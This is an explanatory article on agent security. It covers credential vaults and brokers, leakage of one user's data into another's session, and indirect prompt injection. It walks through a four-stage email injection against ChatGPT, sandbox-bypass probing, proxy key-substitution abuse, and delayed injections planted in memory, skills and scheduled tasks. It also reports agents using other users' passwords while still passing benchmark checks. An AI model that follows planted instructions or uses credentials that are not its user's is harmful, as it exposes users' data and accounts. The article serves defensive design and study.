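In April 2026, Anthropic released Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers on Anthropic's machines. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in the first design, a single container held the harness, the session record and the sandbox. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to steal them. An attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

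The usual remedy is to give each token a narrow scope, so that a thief can do little with it. Anthropic did not want to depend on narrow scopes, because developers would have to guess what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. For example, a developer might think an agent can safely edit documentation in one repository. A more capable model might find that another system runs a script stored beside the documentation, and edit that script.

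Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where the sandbox can't reach them. It stores credentials for outside tools in a vault. When the model calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the outside service, so even the harness never receives the credential. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the vault encrypts what it stores and releases a credential only in response to a signed request. At first, vaults covered only connections to tool servers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced placeholder credentials for command-line programs.

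For a code repository, the service instead uses the access token during set-up to copy the code into the sandbox, then connects that copy to the original so that the agent can send and receive changes without handling the token. Anthropic's post describes this as wiring the token into the "local git remote". Git normally keeps such settings in a plain text file inside the repository, and the post doesn't explain what prevents a command in the sandbox from reading a token there. The proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions is easier to assess because only the limited credential is inside the sandbox.

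Anthropic says the median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60% with the new design. The old design had to start a container before the model could respond. Now the model can start first, and sessions that run no code don't need a container.

Soon after the service's release, outside researchers at Pluto Security (2026) ran commands inside the sandbox and tried to bypass the network proxy by removing its settings and connecting directly to internet addresses, but every attempt failed. The sandbox did contain a readable proxy token that listed every host the agent could contact. The list would show an attacker where to send stolen data, but the token didn't work from another container. Anthropic had also put six hosts on the list that the researchers hadn't allowed, including an error-reporting service.

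Pluto Security calls the vault the platform's strongest security property, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for the network controls, because it mostly describes Anthropic's design and doesn't report trying to steal a stored credential. It did confirm that the agent can read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt, so the vault doesn't protect a key that a developer puts in any of those places.

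The reviewers mainly criticized the default settings. An agent built from the quickstart guide could contact almost any site on the internet and use all eight built-in tools, including a command line, without anyone's approval. Anthropic now recommends an explicit list of permitted hosts. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the Claude Studio interface start with limited network access, but those created through the API still start with unrestricted access.

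A customer also has to trust Anthropic with the keys and the session transcripts. Sessions hosted by Anthropic don't qualify for zero data retention, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says that transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. The shop could protect its payment key in such a vault, but it would lose any retention terms it had negotiated for its customers' records.

### Scope, expiry and destination

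A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits. A token for Slack, the workplace chat service, might allow an agent to read channels and post messages. If the agent only needs to read, the developer should request a token without the right to post, because Anthropic's vault can't remove that right later. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* identifies this as a gap in the service. Narrow scope is still useful despite Anthropic's objection to relying on it, because it limits what the credential can do if a broker has a bug or an attacker misuses the broker.

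Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an application without giving it their password. The application receives an access token that expires and often a refresh token for obtaining new ones. A broker can hold both and renew access during a long task, so the agent never needs either token. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this.

The owner may also need to cancel a credential before it expires. OpenAI warns that deleting it from the vault neither revokes the original token with the service that issued it nor stops a running session. After a credential is replaced, running sessions on Anthropic's service pick up the new value automatically, but an existing OpenAI sandbox keeps using the old one until the developer starts a new session.

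A broker can also bind a credential to one destination and add the real key only to requests for that host. If a manipulated agent sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker receives a meaningless string. OpenAI keeps the list of hosts that may receive a credential separate from the list of hosts that the sandbox may contact, so an agent can browse a site without being able to send it a key. Docker asks users to approve the credential and its destinations when a package from another developer first requests them.

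Developers can accidentally turn this protection off. Anthropic allows them to mark a credential as unrestricted if they can't list its destinations in advance. The proxy then inserts the real key into requests for any host that the environment's network settings permit. According to Anthropic's reference pages, those settings are the only boundary, and an environment created through the API permits nearly every host by default. If both the credential and the network are unrestricted, an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key on the way, even though the agent never sees the key.

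Where the key appears in a request also matters. Most services expect it in a header, but Anthropic's proxy also replaces placeholders in the body unless the developer turns this off. Suppose an agent has a placeholder for a key to Notion, an online workspace, and a planted instruction tells it to write the placeholder into a Notion page. Requests to Notion are permitted, so the proxy could replace the placeholder with the real key and publish it on the page, where the agent could read it. Anthropic recommends limiting replacement to headers when a service allows it, and Docker never replaces placeholders for custom secrets in the body.

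### Acting for a particular user

An agent that serves several people also needs to use the right person's credential. A delegated token lets the agent act for a named user with no more than that user's rights. The service receiving the request can then apply its existing access rules. If an engineer can't open personnel files in Notion, an agent using the engineer's token can't open them either.

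Anthropic's vaults support this by storing each user's credentials separately. The developer's application chooses a vault when it starts a session, but according to hi120ki, the service doesn't check whether the person behind the session owns that vault. Anyone with API access to the same workspace can start an agent with a colleague's vault and read or edit whatever the colleague can. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it occurs even though no token is exposed. To prevent it, hi120ki published an interface that identifies the user through a login service and selects the vault for them. Users can't open Anthropic's console or choose a vault themselves.

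An agent can instead have its own identity. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, works in channels under the organisation's shared identity. Anthropic's proxy checks the agent's requests against an administrator's rules and attaches the organisation's credentials. This is simpler to manage, but the agent may have access that the person asking it for help doesn't. Anthropic regards the choice between the two approaches as unsettled and suggests the answer may be a mixture. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, keeps the user's credentials outside the agent's virtual machine and gives the machine a more limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

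Delegation would help the shop in its website chat. When Ana logs in, the shop can issue a token in her name, and the broker can attach it to every order lookup in that chat. Even if she persuades the model to request Ben's order, the order system will reject the request. Delegation doesn't help with the inbox, because someone who sends an email hasn't logged in. The assistant therefore works with the employee's rights, and the employee can see every order.

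### The refund call

Suppose the shop moves its payment key into a broker that it runs itself. Ana emails that her lamp arrived broken, and the model requests a refund, giving the order number and an amount. The harness runs the refund function, which no longer has the key. The function sends the broker the order number, the amount and a token that identifies the session.

The broker checks that the session belongs to the support assistant and that the request is for the payment provider's refund address. It would reject a request to change the shop's bank details, even though the provider might accept the same key for that. If both checks pass, it adds the key and forwards the request. When the provider replies, the broker copies the status, the amount and a reference number into a new result and discards the rest. The harness adds only this result to the context.

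The forgotten debugging line would no longer leak the key, because it prints what the function sends, and the function never has the key. A similar line in the broker would leak the key to the broker's own log, but not to the model, because the broker returns only those three fields.

A general-purpose proxy doesn't clean replies this thoroughly. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. If a program uses a stored secret to obtain a temporary token, the service's reply brings that token into the sandbox, where the agent can read it. Anthropic recommends that developers obtain the token themselves and store it in the vault. Docker has an optional setting that passes real OAuth tokens into the sandbox, and warns that it weakens isolation. A service could also return a key by repeating the request's headers in an error message. The shop avoids this by choosing which fields to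 return, but it has to write that code for each operation.

The broker is also a valuable target because it holds every key. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up across its products, while a network proxy it had built itself failed. The shop should therefore keep its broker small and use existing software where it can. If it uses Managed Agents with custom tools, it also has to secure the code behind them. Pluto Security notes that these tools run in the customer's own application, outside the protection of Anthropic's sandbox and vault.

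Even if Ana's lamp arrived intact, the refund still goes through, because the session is genuine, the destination is correct and the shop permits refunds. According to Pluto Security, a vault narrows the threat from token theft to misuse of the permissions an agent already has. The broker can check that the refund isn't more than Ana paid and that she hasn't already received one, but it can't check whether the lamp is broken. To prevent false claims, the shop has to limit which refunds the assistant can request without an employee's approval.

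## How does one user's data reach another user's session?

Ana opens the chat on the shop's website and asks when her lamp will arrive. The assistant needs her order record to answer, so a broker can't hide it from the model as it hides the payment key. That record sits in the same database as every other customer's, so the shop has to make sure that Ana's session loads only her own records.

Another customer's data can reach her session by several routes, and most of them don't require an attacker.

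| Route | How it could happen at the shop | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document index | A search of past emails returns Ben's complaint because it resembles Ana's question | No |
| Pooled long-term memory | The assistant saves a note while helping Ben and retrieves it while helping Ana | No |
| Group conversation | An employee asks about a customer in a chat that a courier can also read | No |
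| Shared agent account | The assistant can open any order, and Ana mistypes her order number | No |
| Faulty cache | Software sends Ana an answer that it saved for Ben | No |
| Timing of a shared computation cache | Someone measures response times to work out what other people have typed | Yes |

A dishonest customer can also exploit the routes that leak data by accident, for instance by wording a question to resemble other people's complaints.

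### From search results to response times

Document search for language models usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the search isn't restricted to Ana's own documents, her question about a broken lamp may return Ben's email complaining about his lamp ahead of her own invoice. This can happen even when the search works correctly, because it ranks documents by similarity regardless of who owns them.

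Memory shared between users leaks in the same way, and a saved note may not look like anyone's private data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that serves a research group. While helping one member with crystallography experiments, the agent saves her preferred methods and parameters to a shared "playbook". A colleague later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary of the playbook reveals the direction of the first member's unpublished work.

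When the assistant uses a shared account, the database doesn't check the rights of the person asking, so it returns Ben's order whether Ben, Ana or an employee asked for it. The delegated tokens described earlier would prevent this in the website chat. In a group chat, everyone reads the same reply, so checking only the rights of the employee who asked is not enough if a courier is reading too.

Some applications keep a cache of finished answers and return one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that two customers with nearly identical questions can then receive the same personalised answer. If Ben asks where his parcel is and Ana then asks about hers, she may get Ben's delivery details. The post recommends including the customer's identity in every cache key, the label under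 which software stores a result, and checking for caches that a framework has added without the developer noticing.

On 20 March 2023, a caching error in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. According to OpenAI's incident notice, the fault was in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to communicate with a cache of user information. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The error may also have exposed payment-related details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI fixed the library and added checks that data from the cache belonged to the user requesting it. The error did not involve the language model,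 so training the model to be discreet would not have prevented it.

Timing attacks use a different cache. A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and a provider can store these and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the response starts sooner. If different people share the cache, an attacker can send guesses of how someone else's prompt begins and see which ones get a faster response. Wu and colleagues showed in *I Know What You Asked* (2025) that an attacker could reconstruct other users' prompts this way.

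The attacker has to use the same servers as the victim and guess the text from the beginning, piece by piece. Separate caches for each company would keep outsiders from timing the shop's traffic, but the shop's customers could still time each other's chats, since they all begin with the same system prompt. Full protection requires a separate cache for each customer, which loses some of the speed gained by sharing. Access checks on documents don't prevent this attack, because Ana's data was legitimately in her own context and the attacker measured the traces it left in the cache.

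### Check access before the text enters the context

For the other routes, the central rule is that ordinary software should check whether the current reader may see a piece of data before adding it to the model's context. Once the data is in the context, only the model's behaviour stops the wrong reader from seeing it.

Models don't reliably track who may know what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this is partly because developers train most models on conversations with a single user, which gives the models little practice at it. The report cites Mireshghallah and colleagues for a leakage rate of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several people, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. The figure probably comes from their 2024 conference paper *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, which gave a rate of 39% for GPT-4. That model came out in 2023,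 so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current systems.

Newer models still make such mistakes under some conditions. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stored password that belonged to someone else, in a test designed to provoke misuse. They then told the agents to use a stored password only if it belonged to the person they were serving. Misuse fell from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for a DeepSeek model and from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

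Filtering the model's answer doesn't solve the problem either. Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context* that such a filter acts too late, because the model has already read the forbidden fact. By then the assistant may have put Ben's address into a tool call. Even if it hasn't, the address may have affected its answer in ways that a search for the address won't find.

The shop could instead search all its documents and have ordinary code discard the results that Ana isn't allowed to read. This keeps Ben's email out of the context as long as the check runs before anything else uses the results. But many systems pass search results through a second model that ranks them, or write them to a log. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites an argument by Namboothiri that the access check has to come before any learned component, such as the ranking model, because searching first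 exposes unauthorised content by design.

Discarding results after the search can also leave too few. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) works out when this happens, in a study of how to hide newly added documents that might be poisoned. Suppose the assistant wants *k* results and the search fetches α times as many to allow for losses. If *h* is the share of fetched results that the filter removes, the assistant gets fewer than *k* results when

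*h* > 1 − 1/α

If the assistant needs five emails and the search fetches 20 (α = 4), it will have too few whenever more than 15 of them belong to other people. This will often happen in a shop with thousands of customers, because nearly all the emails that resemble Ana's complaint about a broken lamp come from other customers. The search would have to fetch hundreds or thousands of emails to be sure of finding hers. The average share of hidden documents is also a poor guide, since a few questions may lose almost all their results while most lose none.

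A filter inside the search avoids this shortage by considering only documents that Ana may read, but it may miss a relevant email among them. Large indexes are fast because they compare a question with only some of the documents, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* cites work by Chronis and colleagues showing that filters break the assumptions behind this shortcut. Changes to permissions may also take time to reach every copy of the index. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, how soon a document disappears from the results depends on how the database keeps its copies consistent.

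Separate indexes are the simplest protection. If each customer's emails are in their own index and the harness opens only Ana's, no ranking error can bring up Ben's. The shop would keep its return policy and assembly guides in a common index that every session can search. This works well for customers, who have few documents and clear ownership. A filter on access rights works better inside a company where hundreds of overlapping teams share files, because separate indexes would require a copy of each document in every index whose readers may see it, and someone would have to update all the copies when a team changes.

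### The order lookup

Whichever filter the shop chooses, the software has to know who is asking. A developer might write the order lookup so that the model supplies both the customer and the order:

```
# Unsafe: the model chooses whose order to read
def get_order(customer_id, order_id):
    return db.find(customer=customer_id, order=order_id)
```

This function appears to check ownership, since it returns an order only if the customer number matches. But the model writes the customer number. If Ana types that she is Ben and gives his number, the model may put it in the tool call, and the database will find a perfect match. The model could also copy the wrong number from earlier in the conversation without any deception. The safer version takes the customer's identity from the login:

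```
# Safer: the harness supplies the session
def get_order(order_id, session):
    customer_id = session.logged_in_customer
    return db.find(customer=customer_id, order=order_id)
```

The model's tool definition lists only the order number. The harness adds the session when it runs the function, and the session's customer number comes from the website's login system. Ana can still persuade the model to request Ben's order, but the lookup searches only her own orders and finds nothing. The reply should be the same whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, she could learn which order numbers are real by trying them. Liu's system follows the same principle when someone requests a stored memory they aren't allowed to access.

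This protects one function. The shop may later add others that list recent purchases or search delivery notes, and a developer only has to forget the customer filter once. Row-level access rules move the check into the database, where it applies to every query on a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rule for the order table could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

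CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id =
         current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

Before each group of queries, the harness sets `app.customer_id` to the number from the login. The database then adds the policy's condition to every query, so even a function that asks for all orders gets only Ana's. For document search too, tianpan.co recommends enforcing access in the database rather than in the service that calls it. The pgvector extension stores embeddings in PostgreSQL, so the same kind of rule can cover the shop's emails.

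The rule can fail if the shop sets it up badly. PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner, so the assistant needs an ordinary account. Servers also commonly reuse a database connection for different customers. If the harness doesn't reset the customer number each time, the database may treat Ben as Ana, much as ChatGPT's users received replies meant for others. And if the model can write its own database queries, it can include a command that changes `app.customer_id`, so the identity would again come from the model. Such an agent needs a separate database account for each user, or a tool that accepts only a fixed set of queries.

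Row-level rules protect the inbox less, because the assistant works with the employee's rights and can load Ben's record while it writes to Ana. The shop can reduce the danger by starting a new context for every email and having the harness load only the order that the email concerns. Nothing from Ben's case would then remain when the assistant turns to Ana's. An email that quotes Ben's order number could still bring up his record. The harness can limit the harm by sending any reply about an order to the address stored with that order.

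### Pooled memory

An assistant's memory needs the same check as its documents, but developers may overlook this because the assistant writes the entries itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes *MemLeak*, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traces leaks between users to searches of a pooled memory that return another user's entries. In the study's experiments with synthetic users, any one of three measures could block these leaks: separate stores, a filter on recorded ownership, or an ownership check on the results before they entered the context. The measures differ in cost and in how many ways a developer can get them wrong, but each works if the ownership records are correct.

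So and colleagues measured how often a pooled memory exposes another user's data and how often an agent then acts on it. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email, shopping and payments with 99 fictional users. The memory held one note for each of the 763 logins in those users' past sessions, including the username and password. For each of 414 tasks, the software retrieved the five notes that best matched the user's request. In the main configuration, those five included another user's password for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Other search methods and settings gave rates from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the memory by user eliminated the exposure.

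The agents rarely used these passwords. A DeepSeek model acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. The exposure rate therefore overstates how often a pooled memory leads to actions in the wrong account, though each exposure is still a confidentiality failure.

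In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own password for one app with another user's valid password, under a heading that described it as a record from "my previous sessions". All seven models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-6, used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. Each model changed the other user's account in 4 to 15 of 35 runs. When the researchers left the user's own password in the memory alongside the other user's, misuse almost disappeared in the two models they checked.

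The usual way of scoring agents can miss this harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Writing the owner's name into each note prevented most of the misuse. Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs when notes began with "Earlier session for" and a name instead of "Earlier session:", with the rest of the note unchanged. The name's position, or the wording around it, also mattered. When the name was in a tag at the end of a line, misuse still occurred in 23 of 35 runs with DeepSeek and 28 of 35 with Sonnet. When memories contained only the user's own passwords, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the named notes, apparently because agents trusted those notes less.

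A name in a note is only text, and it can be wrong. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name beside someone else's password, DeepSeek and Sonnet used the password in 32 and 30 of 35 runs in one format, about as often as when the note had no name. The harness must take the owner's name from the authenticated session when it saves a note, just as the order lookup must take the customer number from the login. So and colleagues treat names as an addition to separate memories, not a substitute for them.

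A broker would keep passwords out of the memory, but not customer details. The study doesn't show how often an assistant would confuse two customers' addresses, but the experiment suggests that a note is especially risky when it isn't labelled with an owner and is the only one that fits the request. An assistant that finds a single unlabelled address in its memory may well assume it is Ana's.

### Harm without disclosure

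One user's notes can also spoil another user's results without revealing anything private. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied preferences and definitions that were right for the person who stated them but wrong for someone else. In one example, a hospital employee asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Later, a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets the wrong number, with no sign that the agent used someone else's definition.

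The researchers wrote 34 such conventions by hand for three sets of tasks, two involving hospital databases and one involving a Slack workspace. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The earlier conversation changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the set. In one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were visible breakdowns.

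These percentages don't predict how often the problem occurs at work. The researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, and they tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model might ask what "last year" means. But even a stronger model could have the same problem if it treats saved notes as reliable, because it can't tell that a definition applied to one person unless the note records that.

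Yang and colleagues also tested a cleaning step, in which a language model removed personal preferences and local definitions from each exchange before the agent saved it. Contamination dropped from 57% to 6% in the Slack tasks, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the hospital databases. In the hospital tasks, the agent saved both the conversation and the code it had written, and the cleaning step rewrote the text but left the code largely unchanged. A rule such as rounding all costs survived in the code, and the agent copied it for the next user.

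Separate memories would prevent both this contamination and the disclosure of private data. But some conventions, such as the shop's definition of a late delivery, should be shared with everyone. The agent can't tell from one conversation whether an employee has stated a company rule or a personal preference, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide.

### Conversations with several readers

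Giving each user a separate memory doesn't settle what an assistant may say when several people are present. Suppose the shop's manager talks to the assistant privately and also uses it in a group chat with an employee and a courier from the delivery firm. Labeling a stored fact with the manager's name doesn't show whether she mentioned it in private or to the group.

Liu's solution is to record who was present when the assistant learned each fact. He calls this set the fact's audience. A fact may enter a later context only if everyone who can read the new conversation belonged to that audience:

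viewers(conversation) ⊆ audience(fact)

If the assistant learned about a delayed lorry in the group chat, it may mention this in a private talk with the courier, who was also in the group chat. If the manager told it privately that she plans to change delivery firms, it may not mention this in the group chat, even if she asks. In her own private session, she can draw on everything. Adding a reader to a conversation can reduce what the assistant may recall but never increase it.

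The software gets the list of readers from the messaging system, following the rule about authenticated identity. When the system's information is missing or contradictory, the software assumes that anyone might be reading and loads only public facts. A planted memory can't reach anyone outside its audience, but it can still mislead the people in it.

Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry and conversations with unclear membership, and no forbidden fact entered the context in any of them. This confirms that the software applied the rule in those scenarios, but it doesn't measure resistance to real attackers, because a correct membership test can't let a forbidden fact through. The comparison system's design also guaranteed that it would leak. Liu acknowledges both points. His design assumes that the messaging system identifies the participants correctly.

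Summaries are more difficult. Liu's system stores facts about people and things, with a summary of each person or thing that may combine several conversations. The summary doesn't record which conversation each part came from, so the software withholds it from everyone except the assistant's owner. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that a summary needs its own check against all the entries that went into it. An organisation that wants to share summaries therefore has to record each summary's sources when creating it.

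The rule also blocks some harmless recall. If the manager tells the employee and the courier the same news in separate conversations, the assistant still can't mention it when all three are together. Liu accepts this, because relaxing the rule would require software to judge whether two facts are the same, and a wrong judgement could leak one of them.

A person's access rights can change after the assistant saves a fact. Under Liu's rule, a courier who was in the group last spring remains in the audience of everything said there, even if his firm has since lost the contract. Lin and colleagues instead require access to follow a person's current rights, so the same search returns less once those rights end. They propose testing systems with three versions of one project history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and gets it back. The shop could combine the two rules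 by checking both the original audience and a current list of people who may use the assistant.

### Is shared memory worth the risk?

When an organisation separates every user's memory, its assistant can't use what it learns from one user to help another. If it has learned from Ben's case that a certain lamp often arrives with a loose switch, Ana would benefit from knowing that too. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of privacy in systems where several users' agents work together, measures this trade-off. A hybrid memory that included a shared store raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5%. It also cut the messages that agents exchanged from 12.7 to 6.1, because they could look up what they would otherwise have asked each other.

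Information became visible to someone who shouldn't have had access to it in 36.5% of cases, up from 11.0%, and the shared store accounted for most of the rise. Private memories had the lowest rate of any memory design, at 10.1%. The benchmark's privacy instructions didn't eliminate leaks from shared memory. *GateMem* (2026), which tests shared memories on usefulness, access control and deletion together, likewise finds that current designs are brittle, even when they do well on ordinary recall tests.

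These results count against putting everything in a common store and letting the agents decide what to reveal, but they don't rule out sharing that software controls. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, which tracks who may use which resources as permissions change. Each agent sees only the part of the common store that its user may read.

Controlled sharing may add fairly little overhead when the permissions are clear. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) simulates a company in which agents save the results of database queries so that colleagues can reuse them. Its software tracks which columns each result came from, and lets a department reuse a result only if that department has the necessary rights. This required about 13 more queries per 100 requests than unrestricted sharing, and each check took less than a ten-millionth of a second.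 The simulation contained no language model and had perfect information about where each result came from. A real company would have to collect that information, and would probably find gaps in it.

Permissions are less clear when the memory holds facts about people. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests shared memory by giving each simulated user a set of private facts, based on survey answers about what people consider sensitive. The same type of information can be private for one user and not for another, so a single list of forbidden topics isn't enough. The paper hides the private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt, and checks whether an agent that comes across them passes them on to its memory or to another user's. This could happen at the shop, where a customer may mention an illness while explaining why she missed a delivery.

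The shop can avoid relying on its assistant for such judgements during a conversation by giving each customer a separate memory and keeping a common one, which only staff can add to, for facts about products and procedures. The assistant may propose an entry about the loose switch, and an employee can remove Ben's name, confirm that the fault is common and approve the entry. The employee also has to review any code or template that comes with it, since the hospital experiments showed how a personal rule can survive in those. The review takes time, and some useful knowledge will never reach the common memory because nobody gets round to approving it.

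## How does text from outside take control of a model that reads it?

An employee approves every entry in the shop's shared memory, but nobody reads the inbox before the assistant does, so a stranger's email goes straight into its context. Most leaks between customers are accidental, but an indirect injection is a deliberate attempt to change what the assistant does.

### Four stages of an attack

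In March 2026, OpenAI described an email attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers had reported to it in 2025. The attack shows how a stranger's message can cause a user's assistant to act.

The attacker first has to plant the text, and in this case an email to the victim was enough. It read like a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting and listed mostly ordinary office tasks. One task involved an employee's name and address, which, according to the email, the assistant could find elsewhere in the inbox. The attacker also claimed that the assistant had permission to send those details to a supposed compliance system.

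The email can affect the model only once the harness retrieves it. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might contain information about a new employee process. That request covered the attacker's email, so the email entered the context. An email assistant routinely reads new messages, whereas an agent may never visit a web page where someone has planted text.

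The model then has to change its plan. The user's request may have helped the attacker here, because the user wanted thorough research into a process and the email seemed to describe a step in that process. A model that looked up the employee's address could appear to be doing the job well.

In the last stage, the model requests a tool call that sends the address out, and the harness runs the call if the user's assistant is generally allowed to contact outside services.

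With that request from the user, the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI gives no rate for other requests. If the user had asked only when a meeting started, the assistant might never have opened the email, or might have had less reason to follow its instructions.

An attack must complete all four stages, so a defence can stop it at any of them. The brokers and access checks described earlier limit what data the model can retrieve and which of its requests succeed. Training, instructions and filters are meant to stop the planted text from changing the model's plan.

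### Why it is like recognising a lie

Early injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct commands for visiting AI agents. Models often followed these commands because their training hadn't exposed them to hostile text. OpenAI says that newer models are less vulnerable to this, and that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with false pretexts.

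Suppose two customers each email a shop to say that a manager has approved their refund, and only one is telling the truth. The emails could be identical, so the shop can't tell from the text alone which one is false. Some companies sell filters, sometimes called AI firewalls, that try to classify incoming text as an injection or as harmless. OpenAI says these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

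An employee who doubted the email could ask the manager. The shop could give its assistant a similar check by keeping a list of approved refunds that only managers can edit. The assistant would then look up the approval instead of judging whether the customer was honest.

Companies already protect themselves this way from mistakes by human support staff. Companies expect some customers to deceive an employee, so their systems cap the refunds an employee can give and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls that a person in its position would be under.

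### Attacks that wait

An injection can take effect long after the model finishes the request that brought it in. If the assistant saves part of a hostile email as a note, the harness can load that note weeks later, after the employee has deleted the email. The later session contains no suspicious message, so a filter that checks only new emails and web pages will miss the injection. The previous section described notes that mislead other users by accident, but here an attacker chooses the note's contents.

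*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares immediate and delayed attacks using 1,896 test cases. In a delayed case, the agent reads planted text in a tool's output while handling an ordinary request. The text remains in the conversation history, the agent's memory or a skill (here, a set of reusable instructions that the agent can update) when the user makes a second, harmless request. Another language model simulated the outputs of 330 tools, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had carried out the exact harmful action.

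The planted text was an instruction that had no effect until the later request, an instruction that made the agent ask the user for missing details before acting, or a false fact. The table gives the average success rates across seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Acts during the same request | Acts later from the conversation | Acts later from memory | Acts later from a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
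| A dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False facts worked best because the model doesn't have to disobey anyone. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the correct function but deleted a different product, because its saved product number came from the attacker. When the same model read the planted text during the original request, it asked for confirmation before deleting anything. GPT-5.4 followed false facts in 0.7% of immediate cases and 63.3% of cases where they had entered a skill.

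Some of the gap between immediate and delayed attacks may come from the wording of the planted text, because the researchers used a different template for each kind of storage. They also left out tasks the agent couldn't complete even when the user directly asked for the harmful action. The percentages are therefore better for comparing weaknesses than for predicting how often real attacks succeed. In a smaller test with OpenCode, an agent program with working file, database and web functions, two models still carried out about 40% of 150 delayed attacks.

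Planted text could still manipulate a model after a delay. When Li and colleagues lengthened the delay to 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for false facts in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for false facts in skills. Planted text could also take effect in a new session if the memory survived. One Qwen model had acted on 41.0% of the dormant instructions it had written to memory, and the total rose to 85.6% after it had a second opportunity to act on them in a new session.

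Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, separated the two things that a delayed attack needs. The agent must save the planted text, and it must later act on it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(saved) × P(acted on, if saved)

One study tested five models in Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that can save text in two places: a memory file, which it loads at the start of each session, and a list of scheduled tasks, which it wakes up to perform every 30 minutes, even when the user is away. In each of the benchmark's 101 attack tasks, the attacker plants text once and does nothing more. Of these attacks, 35 act immediately, 30 use the schedule and 36 use the memory file.

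Saving rates varied widely. GPT-5.4 added the attacker's task to its schedule in one of 30 cases, while Qwen3-235B did so in 28 (93.3%). Qwen then carried out 89.3% of the tasks it had saved, for an overall success rate of about 83%. All five models acted on more than 80% of the scheduled tasks they had saved, and four acted on at least 66% of the saved memory entries. The attacks showed no steady decline over five later rounds, each with a fresh agent.

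The harness probably contributed to this. Nanobot tells the model to apply saved preferences as standing instructions without asking for confirmation, and to execute scheduled tasks exactly as written, so a model that obeys a planted entry is also obeying its operator. When Xu and colleagues moved the memory attacks to another harness, Hermes, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hermes has a scanner for malicious memory entries, but it detected none of the 89 attack files. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which they think Hermes's larger set of tools brought out.

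The memory results also overstate how often a planted entry would cause harm in daily use, because the researchers repeated a follow-up request that matched the entry. Most requests to a real assistant would be unrelated to it. Scheduled tasks, by contrast, run regardless of what the user asks.

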